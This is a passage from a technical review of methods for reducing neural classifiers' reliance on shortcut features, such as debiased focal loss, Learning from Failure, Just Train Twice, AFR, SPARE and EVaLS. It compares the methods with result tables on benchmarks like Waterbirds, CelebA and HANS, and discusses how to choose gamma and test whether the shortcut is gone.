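Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS. Their bias model used word-overlap features: whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, whether they occur there as one unbroken string or as a branch of its parse tree, the share of words the two sentences have in common, and how similar BERT's representations of those words are. They compared debiased focal loss with a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities during training so that the main model gets little gradient when the bias model is right. HANS scores are averages of four runs.

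| Training loss | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5% | 61.9% ± 1.9 |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% ± 0.6 |
| Debiased focal loss, gamma 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% ± 0.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, gamma 3 | 82.8% | 72.0% ± 1.4 |

The last row is optimistic because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose that gamma by its score on HANS itself, as some competing work had done. With the default gamma of 2, the gain over cross-entropy was 7.4 points. The gain would be 4.5 points against the cross-entropy networks that Rajič and colleagues trained without early stopping, which reached 64.8%. That is still much more than the 0.4 points that plain focal loss added in the same runs.

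Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's version, with a gamma of 1, scored 69.2%, so the results don't show any harm from the larger gamma. Part of the improvement could again come from the model answering "entailed" less often. In Rajič's early-stopped runs, the separation of 1.0 between entailed and non-entailed pairs would allow about 69% accuracy at the best threshold. But the main model's losses correlated less with the bias model's losses than they did under cross-entropy, which is some evidence that the main model relied less on the features the bias model uses.

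The benefit depended on the bias model. With a bias model that used only the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.9% on MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but the HANS score fell slightly, to 60.6%. Averaging the predictions of the two bias models helped with both shortcuts, giving 78.4% on the hard pairs and 69.1% on HANS.

Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy where the shortcut works. Trained with cross-entropy, InferSent scored 84.2% on ordinary SNLI test pairs and 68.9% on the hard ones. With debiased focal loss, it scored 73.5% and 73.1%. The nearly equal scores suggest that the cue no longer helped, but that the network hadn't learned enough about the sentences to replace it. BERT lost only one point on the ordinary pairs and gained 2.5 on the hard ones.

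The benefit carried over to some data with different shortcuts. BERT networks trained on SNLI with debiased focal loss outperformed those trained with cross-entropy by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ten of twelve other inference datasets. The two exceptions were versions of MultiNLI, whose shortcuts closely resemble SNLI's. The gains were modest, and the researchers tuned gamma separately for each dataset.

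### Training a network to be biased

In most applications nobody can write down the features of the shortcut. Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues built on their finding that networks learn easy cues first, doesn't require this. It trains two networks of the same kind side by side, and uses generalised cross-entropy to make one of them depend on the easy cue:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(b) = \frac{1-b^{q}}{q}$$

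This robust loss protects a network from wrong labels by giving hard examples little influence. Here the aim is for the bias model to ignore the counter-examples.

A bias model that can use only a 95% reliable shortcut learns a confidence of 0.95 under cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy with the usual q of 0.7 divides the true log-odds by 1 - q, or 0.3, which raises the confidence to about 0.99995. Focal loss lowers confidence instead. At a confidence of 0.99995, a counter-example has only about a thousandth of the gradient it would have under cross-entropy, so training does little to make the bias model memorise it.

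The main model trains with cross-entropy, and each example's weight is its *relative difficulty*:

$$W = \frac{-\log b}{-\log b - \log p_t}$$

If b is 0.05, the weight of a counter-example rises from 0.65 to 0.97 as the main model's p_t rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Under plain focal loss, the weight would fall from 0.64 to 0.01 over the same range. A majority example gets a weight near zero as long as the bias model's loss on it is much smaller than the main model's.

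The next table shows accuracy on test images in which the cue and the label are independent, except for CelebA, where it shows accuracy on counter-examples alone.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 99% with the usual colour | 50.3% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99% with the usual damage | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 52.5% | 81.2% |

On CelebA, group DRO, which uses group labels, scored only 2.2 points higher than Nam and colleagues' method. Nam and colleagues also made a dataset of photographs showing six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock face, and tested networks on the same actions in other places. Their method raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%.

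The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature and that the bias model learns little else. An experiment tested the second assumption by training the bias model with ordinary cross-entropy instead. On Colored MNIST, this model got about half of the counter-examples right, while the deliberately biased one did little better than chance. With the cross-entropy bias model, the main model's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than with ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%.

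The debiased focal weight would have the same problem. If the bias model learns to recognise the bird and b rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the weight at a gamma of 2 drops from 0.90 to 0.01, so the counter-example is weighted like a majority example.

### A focal weight without a named shortcut

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, combine the two approaches. They also train the bias model with generalised cross-entropy, but they weight the main model's loss by (1 - b)^q, where q is at most 1. They argue that this is simpler than relative difficulty, because Nam's code has to smooth the losses over time and rescale them within each class to keep training stable.

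A small exponent gamma makes sense when the bias model is this confident. In the idealised case above, a gamma of 0.3 would balance the majority and the minority exactly, whereas a gamma of 2 would give each minority example over 300 million times the weight of a majority example. A real bias model won't be that extreme, but a gamma chosen for one bias model may be far too large for another.

Signal is Harder also includes a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image. One encoder produces the numbers for the main model and another produces those for the bias model. At test time, the method changes the second set of numbers just enough to make the bias model fail, then reconstructs the image so that a person can see what changed. On Colored MNIST, this often changed the colour but not the digit, though sometimes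 nothing visible changed. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two sets of numbers overlapped too much for the pictures to be useful.

The table gives accuracy on test images in which the cue and the label are independent.

| Counter-examples in training | Colored MNIST: ERM | Learning from Failure | Signal is Harder | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ERM | Learning from Failure | Signal is Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
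| 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 86.1% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 85.2% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.8% |

Signal is Harder did much better than Learning from Failure on the coloured digits, but somewhat worse on the damaged photographs when counter-examples were rare. Because the two methods also use different networks, Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the weights more fairly by putting relative difficulty into their own network. The focal weight gave higher accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, including 80.0% against 74.2% on Colored MNIST with 1% counter-examples. This is probably the best direct evidence for using a focal-type weight against shortcuts, though it comes from two artificial datasets.

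With 20% counter-examples, ERM beat both methods on Colored MNIST by almost ten points or more. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think the shortcut is probably no longer the easier thing to learn in that case. ERM already gets 95% of the digits right, so a method that shifts weight away from most of the training set has little room to improve on it and could do much worse. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut usually won't know the share of counter-examples either, so they can't easily tell which row of the table applies.

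### Making the bias model too small for the task

Another way to keep a bias model from learning the intended feature is to make it too simple. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used a bias model with a single four-channel convolutional layer and a linear classifier. They trained it first, then weighted each image's loss in a much larger network by 1 - b, which is the debiased focal factor with a gamma of 1. They rescaled the weights to add up to 1 in every training batch.

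They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They gave 30% of the training images a shortcut, either a short line whose colour depended on the class or a faint pattern of noise. None of the images had the wrong class's shortcut, so the training set contained no counter-examples. But the other 70% had no shortcut, and the large network could learn the intended feature from those.

A simple classifier predicted from the weights alone whether each image contained a shortcut. When the shortcut was the line, the classifier was right 91.5% of the time with weights from the small network and 70.0% with weights from a network as large as the main one. Calling every image shortcut-free would also be right 70% of the time, so the large network's weights carried essentially no information about the shortcut. The large network had enough capacity to fit both kinds of image.

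The small network's weights raised the main model's accuracy on test images with a misleading shortcut to nearly its level on the other images, but slightly lowered its accuracy on images where the shortcut was right. The large network's weights helped less and also lowered accuracy on images without a shortcut. The small network was less useful when the two classes were easy to tell apart, as with frogs and ships, probably because it could then learn something about the objects.

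Dagaev and colleagues also suggest using a small network to warn of possible shortcuts. On ordinary digits, a linear classifier scored 90.8% and a 56-layer network 99.6%. When colour revealed the digit, they scored 97.0% and 99.9%, but the models trained on coloured digits fell to 61.7% and 38.4% on digits without that cue. If a very simple model does almost as well as a large one on a supposedly difficult task, it has probably learned a shortcut, and the large model may have learned it too. However, there is no general rule for how small the bias model should be, and a small model may be unable to learn a complicated shortcut.

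### Using an ordinary network's mistakes

Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, neither shrinks the first network nor gives it a special loss. It trains a network with ERM and strong regularisation, stops after a chosen number of epochs, and collects the set E of training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a new model with the loss

$$\frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E} -\log p_{t,i} \;+\; \frac{1}{|E^{c}|}\sum_{i\notin E} -\log p_{t,i}$$

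Here E^c contains the examples the first network got right, and the constant c sets how much more weight its mistakes get. Each example gets either the full extra weight or none, so in a two-label task a counter-example with a b of 0.51 gets none.

This method depends on stopping the first network's training at the right time. If training stops too early, the network misclassifies nearly every example. If it runs too long, the network memorises the counter-examples and E is almost empty.

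Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid this by measuring the first network's confidence on images it has never trained on. They put 80% of the training data in one part and 20% in another, and train a network on the larger part with ordinary ERM until it converges. They then freeze everything except its last layer and retrain that layer on the smaller part, with weights

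$$w_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-k\,b_i}$$

In this formula, b_i is the first network's probability for the label, k sets the strength of the reweighting, and β is one divided by the number of examples in the class. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. The first network may have memorised every waterbird on land in the larger part, but that doesn't help it with those in the smaller part, so they still have a low b_i.

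The table compares worst-group accuracy for this method (AFR), Just Train Twice and ERM. Most of the ERM and Just Train Twice results come from earlier papers.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | 4.4% | 52.3% | 56.0% |

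AFR took about 6% longer to train than ERM on average, while Just Train Twice took about three times as long as ERM. However, AFR can only work if the first network has already learned the intended feature, since the last layer can't create new features. The smaller part of the data also has to include some minority examples. On Waterbirds, a fifth of the data would contain only about 11 waterbirds on land.

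Qiu and colleagues also replaced their exponential weight with (1 - b)^gamma, the focal factor, computed once and frozen. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.3%, compared with 90.4% for the exponential version, a difference smaller than the standard deviations. In the twelve-dataset benchmark, plain focal loss reached only 71.6% on Waterbirds, even with idealised model selection. The shape of the weight can't explain this gap. Unlike plain focal loss, AFR uses a fixed bias model, unseen examples and last-layer retraining, and its class weights alone produced part of the improvement.

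On CelebA, the method had a problem that no other weight formula would have fixed. Blond women follow the shortcut, but the first network often gets them wrong too, and they outnumber blond men by about 14 to one. Setting k high enough to emphasise blond men therefore gave far too much weight to blond women, and accuracy on other groups fell. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small network to find a function of the first network's predictions and the label that would give all four groups equal weight, but it failed. With true group labels, retraining the same last layer reached 86%.

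### Which minority examples do these methods miss?

SPARE, by Yang and colleagues, finds clusters early in training and samples each example with a probability that falls as its cluster gets larger. A blond man's weight therefore depends on the size of his cluster, and his exact b is used only to assign him to that cluster.

This could also get around the limit that Qiu and colleagues demonstrated on CelebA for a fully trained network, because predictions from the first epoch may contain group information that later training removes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in the SPARE experiments. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. City cars usually appear on city backgrounds next to city objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars usually appear on country backgrounds next to animals.

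| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Balancing by true group labels | 82.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 73.9% |

Learning from Failure did no better than ERM on this version of Colored MNIST, though it had worked well on Nam's version. This version has five classes of two digits each, 99.5% of the images in each class share one colour, and the measure is accuracy on the worst group. So a good average on one version of a dataset doesn't guarantee much for the smallest groups on another.

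On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, Just Train Twice found 82.6% of the true minority and SPARE found 92.8%. Because it missed more of the minority, Just Train Twice reduced accuracy on insects without the usual green leaves from 91.7% with ERM to 75.0%, while SPARE raised it to 92.9%. Both methods improved accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. This comparison may favour SPARE somewhat, because the researchers labelled the groups after using SPARE's clusters to identify the shortcut.

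The same thing happened with the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. When Just Train Twice used mistakes from the first epoch, accuracy was 8 points lower with an unusual background and 13 points lower with an unusual object. With mistakes from the second epoch, the drops were 23 and 5 points, so reducing reliance on the object had increased reliance on the background. SPARE's drops were 5 and 3 points. When both the background and the object were unusual, SPARE lost 9 points and Just Train Twice lost at least 40.

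Better groups explain only part of SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice's weighting scored 83.1% with its own set of misclassified examples and 86.2% with SPARE's groups, while SPARE's sampling scored 91.6% with the same groups. SPARE also needs the shortcut to stand out early in training, which did not happen on the staircase data in *Complexity Matters*.

### Methods in 2025 and 2026

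Researchers are still developing methods that need no group labels on the training data, but the more recent ones rely less on a bias model's confidence. Neither To and colleagues' prototype ensembles (2025) nor POTER (October 2026) uses a focal-type weight. Jo and colleagues report that POTER had the best worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA among methods that use group labels only for validation, and that it was competitive on CivilComments. It also matched or beat several methods that have group labels for the whole training set. The recent work that *ProME* (2026) cites covers fine-tuning, last-layer correction, group-aware priors and reweighting by influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions.

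AFR most clearly keeps the idea behind the focal weight, though it usually uses an exponential weight instead of the focal factor. Jo and colleagues still include AFR as a baseline.

Recent progress on clean versions of Waterbirds and CelebA looks small. POTER's worst-group accuracy was within a percentage point of what SPARE had reached two years earlier, a difference too small to mean much when the figures come from separate experiments. POTER's clearer advantage is its resistance to wrong labels.

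Most of these methods still need some group labels, because researchers choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. AFR may need very few. On Waterbirds, it got nearly its full benefit with group labels for five validation images, but five images can't represent every group in a dataset with many classes and several shortcuts.

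## How can one choose gamma and check that the shortcut is gone?

Gamma is also hard to choose without group labels. If the shortcut is as common in the validation data as in the training data, selecting on the validation data leads to a gamma near 0. For example, the background-only classifier has a validation cross-entropy of about 0.20 after training with cross-entropy (a gamma of 0) and 0.34 after training with focal loss at a gamma of 2, so selecting by validation loss would lead to cross-entropy. Selecting by accuracy would also favour the background-only classifier, which is 95% accurate overall but has a worst-group accuracy of zero, over a network that recognised 93% of birds on every background. When Rajič and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, ordinary accuracy was highest at the lowest values of gamma, while the HANS score was highest at a gamma of 5.

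Tuning on counter-examples avoids this bias, but someone has to know the shortcut and find examples that contradict it, which focal loss was meant to make unnecessary. Those examples may also be more useful for training than for tuning. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds for a method that retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data. Plain focal loss, which used no group labels, reached 71.6% in the twelve-dataset benchmark.

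### Selecting by the worst class

Class labels are available in any classification task, so one can select by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single class. Yang and colleagues tested this and other rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point, averaged over many training methods.

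| Stop at the point with the | Waterbirds | CelebA | X-rays from two sources | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| highest average of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| lowest cross-entropy | 12.5 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 17.9 |

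Selecting by worst-class accuracy reduced performance the least on average, and selecting by calibration error reduced it the most. Choosing gamma by calibration is therefore risky, especially since focal loss often improves calibration for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters, going without group labels reduced performance by less than 2 points on average.

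However, worst-class accuracy can't detect a shortcut that works equally well for every class. With a 95:5 split in both classes, the background-only classifier scores 95% on both waterbirds and landbirds. This weakness doesn't show up on Waterbirds because its validation set, unlike its training set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so the same classifier would score only 50% in each class. CelebA and the X-rays, where the rule lost 5 to 7 points, are probably a better guide to what happens when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

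Some methods depend on group labels for selection more than the averages show. Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of about 81% on CelebA when researchers used group labels to choose its settings. In the benchmark, where settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy, it reached 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose settings that beat ERM.

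### Building validation groups without labels

Ghaznavi and colleagues try to recover the missing groups from the predictions of a network trained by ERM. Their method, EVaLS, splits the validation data into two parts, one for retraining the network's last layer and one for selection. For retraining, it takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class, on the assumption that the high-loss set contains many counter-examples and the low-loss set contains mostly majority examples.

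To choose k, EVaLS uses an existing algorithm called EIIL to split the selection data into two "environments", subsets in which the shortcut works to different degrees. EIIL relies on the principle that if a network uses only features that are reliable everywhere, the same classifier on those features should be best in every environment. It searches for the split that violates this principle most strongly, given the ERM network's predictions. If the network relies on the background, this split would tend to separate birds on their usual background from birds on the other one. EVaLS then divides both environments by class and selects the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst of the resulting subsets.

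On the datasets with a spurious correlation, the minority's share of a class differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average, compared with 100 for a perfect split. The imperfect split was still good enough for selection, as these worst-group test accuracies show.

| Dataset | ERM | EVaLS, selected by inferred environments | EVaLS, selected by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
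| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 89.4% ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 1.7 |

Ghaznavi and colleagues treat CivilComments and MultiNLI as outside the method's scope because the environments differed too little in their share of minority examples. The difference was only 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of the MultiNLI classes. They also warn that the method may struggle with small datasets.

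True group labels can mislead if they cover only one of several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with images that had an object to classify in the top half and a digit or piece of clothing, coloured red or green, in the bottom half. Both the type of bottom picture and its colour were correlated with the label. Retraining the last layer with groups based only on type gave a worst-group accuracy up to 34.6 points lower than using groups based on both cues. EVaLS did better when it used inferred environments for selection than when it used the incomplete group labels.

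These experiments tuned last-layer retraining, not gamma. For focal loss, one could train a single ERM network, use it to infer the environments once, and score every value of gamma on those environments. If the environments were inferred again from each focal-loss network, each gamma could be scored on a different test. The validation data would still have to contain some counter-examples to the shortcut.

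### Testing for the shortcut

A sweep of gamma should include 0 and several values up to at least 5, with the same search over learning rates for each. It would take about 15 random seeds per setting to bring the standard error of the difference down to half of focal loss's 2.5-point lead over ERM, given how much the benchmark's Waterbirds results varied between runs. One should also save the networks at fixed epochs, because early stopping may let them train longer with one loss than with another. The data used to choose gamma should be separate from the data used to report the result.

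One should then report accuracy for each group and each label, because much of the apparent gain in the HANS experiments came from fewer "entailed" answers. Precision, the share of a label's predictions that are correct, is also worth reporting, because Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. For example, a pneumonia detector could catch more cases in its worst group but also raise many more false alarms.

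The most direct test changes the shortcut and leaves the intended feature alone. With Waterbirds, one can paste each test bird onto a land background and a water background and count how often the prediction flips:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(b_i,\text{land}) \neq h(b_i,\text{water})\bigr]$$

Here b_i is the bird and h is the classifier. The flip rate is 1 for the background-only classifier and 0 for a classifier that uses only the bird. Editing the images may cause a few flips, so the test should also swap one land background for another and measure how often the answer changes. The flip rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a network that always answers "landbird" also has a flip rate of 0.

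Counting flipped predictions can miss a shortcut that still affects the score. After 10,000 steps, the earlier two-feature classifier gets every example right under both losses, so changing the shortcut flips no predictions. But it still moves the score by about 3.1 under cross-entropy and 1.2 under focal loss. Because focal loss shrinks all scores, it is fairer to divide these changes by the effect of changing the intended feature, which moves the score by 7.1 under cross-entropy and 3.3 under focal loss. The resulting ratio is 0.43 under cross-entropy and 0.36 under focal loss, so the shortcut's relative influence falls much less than its raw effect.

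Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, show how large such effects can be. They generated 1,000 images of peafowl alone and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. A classifier built on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set but 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", though none contained one. Some of the lost accuracy may have other causes, since adding firemen changes the composition and the second set was not made by editing the first, but the consistent switch to "fire truck" is harder to explain without a shortcut.

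Text is easier to edit cleanly. In the same study, adding the phrase "chest examination" to every medical note in a test set left the correct labels unchanged, but the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught fell by 2.2 percentage points, and the share of normal cases it recognised rose by 2.1. A standard test set would not have shown that the classifier relied on this harmless phrase.

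### Controls for the focal factor

Even if focal loss lowers the flip rate, the emphasis on hard examples may not be the reason. Focal loss also shrinks the total gradient, much as a lower learning rate would, and the reduction grows as the network fits more of the data. A single lower learning rate can't reproduce that change. A better control trains with cross-entropy but rescales each batch's loss by

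$$c = \frac{\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{focal}}\|}{\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}\|}$$

Both gradients are computed on the current network and batch, and c is held constant when computing the update. The update then has the direction of the cross-entropy gradient and the length of the focal one. If this control performs as well as focal loss, smaller steps explain the gain. The control matters most for plain gradient descent, since Adam largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient.

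Another control is to shift the decision threshold of a network trained with cross-entropy. For HANS, one would raise the probability of entailment the network needs to answer "entailed" until it answers "non-entailed" as often as the focal-loss network does. If the two networks then have similar accuracies, focal loss has made the network answer "non-entailed" more readily without making it better at telling the labels apart. This control is also important for CelebA, where blond men are the only very small group and answering "blond" more often would raise their accuracy. Shifting the threshold can help less on Waterbirds, because the two minority groups have different labels and a shift that helps one hurts the other. One should choose the threshold on validation data, as with gamma.

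Class weighting alone, with gamma at 0, tests whether the gain comes from a better balance between labels. It should get the same tuning as focal loss. In Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, class weighting had a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, against 71.6% for focal loss and 69.1% for ERM. This lead over ERM is focal loss's only clear lead on a shortcut dataset, and it isn't evidence that emphasizing hard examples helped, because class weighting did at least as well while treating waterbirds on land and on water alike. On CelebA, class weighting reached 69.6% and focal loss 56.9%. An experiment that uses the object-detection version of focal loss, which includes the class weight alpha, should compare the full loss with alpha alone.

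### Weighting during training or adjusting afterwards

The case for adjusting predictions after training has recent support. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied tasks in which one kind of mistake matters much more than the others, such as missing a case of pneumonia. They gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and compared two procedures. One trains on the weighted loss. The other trains on ordinary cross-entropy and then adjusts the predicted probabilities q with the same weights w:

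$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

They trained deep networks on chest X-rays and vision transformers on CIFAR images, five times for each procedure. They scaled the weights so that a network predicting only the class frequencies would have the same loss under both procedures. This makes it less likely that a difference in effective learning rate caused the result. The table gives averages on test data. The accuracies count each correct answer according to the weight of its class.

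| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Weighted accuracy: weighted training | Weighted accuracy: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
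| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every case, even though weighted training used that loss as its objective. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. Accuracy differed much less, and for two of the X-ray classes it did not differ at all.

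Autor and colleagues argue that heavy weights leave the network less to gain from learning more. With two classes, a network trained with these weights should predict about 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. The weighted loss therefore falls only a little when the network learns to tell these patients apart, while an unweighted loss falls much more.

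This is a reason to include an adjusted cross-entropy network as a baseline, but it isn't a direct test of focal loss. The study used fixed class weights, didn't measure reliance on a shortcut, and used test data to pick the best point in training for both procedures. Adjusting probabilities also can't remove a shortcut. If a network gives a waterbird on land and a landbird on land the same probabilities, no adjustment can separate them.

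### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

When counter-examples are scarce, researchers can look for signs of a shortcut in the model's weights or internal representations. Păduraru and colleagues' method, BEE, trains a linear classifier on frozen representations from a model such as CLIP. CLIP also represents text, so each class's weights can start as the representation of the class name. Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps predict the label, including shortcuts.

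BEE then extracts phrases from captions of the training images and uses a language model and a dictionary to remove those that describe a class. It scores each remaining concept c for class k by

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{\top}M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top}M(c)$$

where w_k is the trained weight vector and M(c) is the concept's representation. A high score means the concept fits this class much better than at least one other. On Waterbirds, the method found "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds.

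It can do this without any counter-examples. Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training data, so reweighting had no counter-examples to upweight, and added a penalty that kept every class's weights equally similar to the concepts BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% with ERM to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used randomly chosen neutral concepts. On the toxic comments it rose from 18.6% to 31.3%, but on CelebA only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

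BEE lists possible shortcuts, but people still have to decide which ones are real. Its waterbird list included "swimming" and "flying", which describe the bird's behaviour more than the background. It can also miss a cue that the captions don't mention. BEE examines a linear classifier on frozen representations, so it doesn't show what a whole network trained with focal loss has learned. The next step is to change the suspected cue in real inputs and count how many predictions change. bit-ml, the group that developed BEE, also recommends this in its online guide.

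*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) looks for shortcuts in the network's representations without naming them. It finds directions shared by held-out examples from different classes that receive the same prediction, then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the label. When the model was selected by worst-class accuracy, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 83.4%. However, randomly chosen directions also improved the network in a test on chest X-rays, so a better score doesn't prove the method has found the real shortcut. The method also needs informative held-out examples. On Waterbirds, using the training data instead helped little because the network already classified most of those images correctly.

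If the shortcut is known, one can measure whether a network represents it in the same way as the label. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains two linear classifiers on a layer's representations, one to predict the label and one to predict the shortcut. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

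$$\mathrm{CDRE} = \left|\frac{w_c^{\top}w_s}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}\right|$$

A CDRE near 0 means the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and a CDRE of 1 means they lie along the same line. Singh tested two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on film reviews and sentence pairs with shortcuts in 99% of the training data. When capital letters marked the negative reviews, Llama had a final CDRE of 0.28 and scored 30 points lower on reviews without the shortcut. A penalty that reduced CDRE to 0.07 raised Llama's accuracy on those reviews from 69.6% to 79.6%.

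These results need replication. The main experiments used one random seed, and the plots of other seeds are labeled "illustrative". The four reported gains from the penalty, across two models and two tasks, are all exactly 10.0 points. A low CDRE also doesn't rule out a shortcut. When a speaker's name revealed the sentiment of a review, Llama's final CDRE was only 0.007, yet its accuracy was 14 points lower on reviews without the name.
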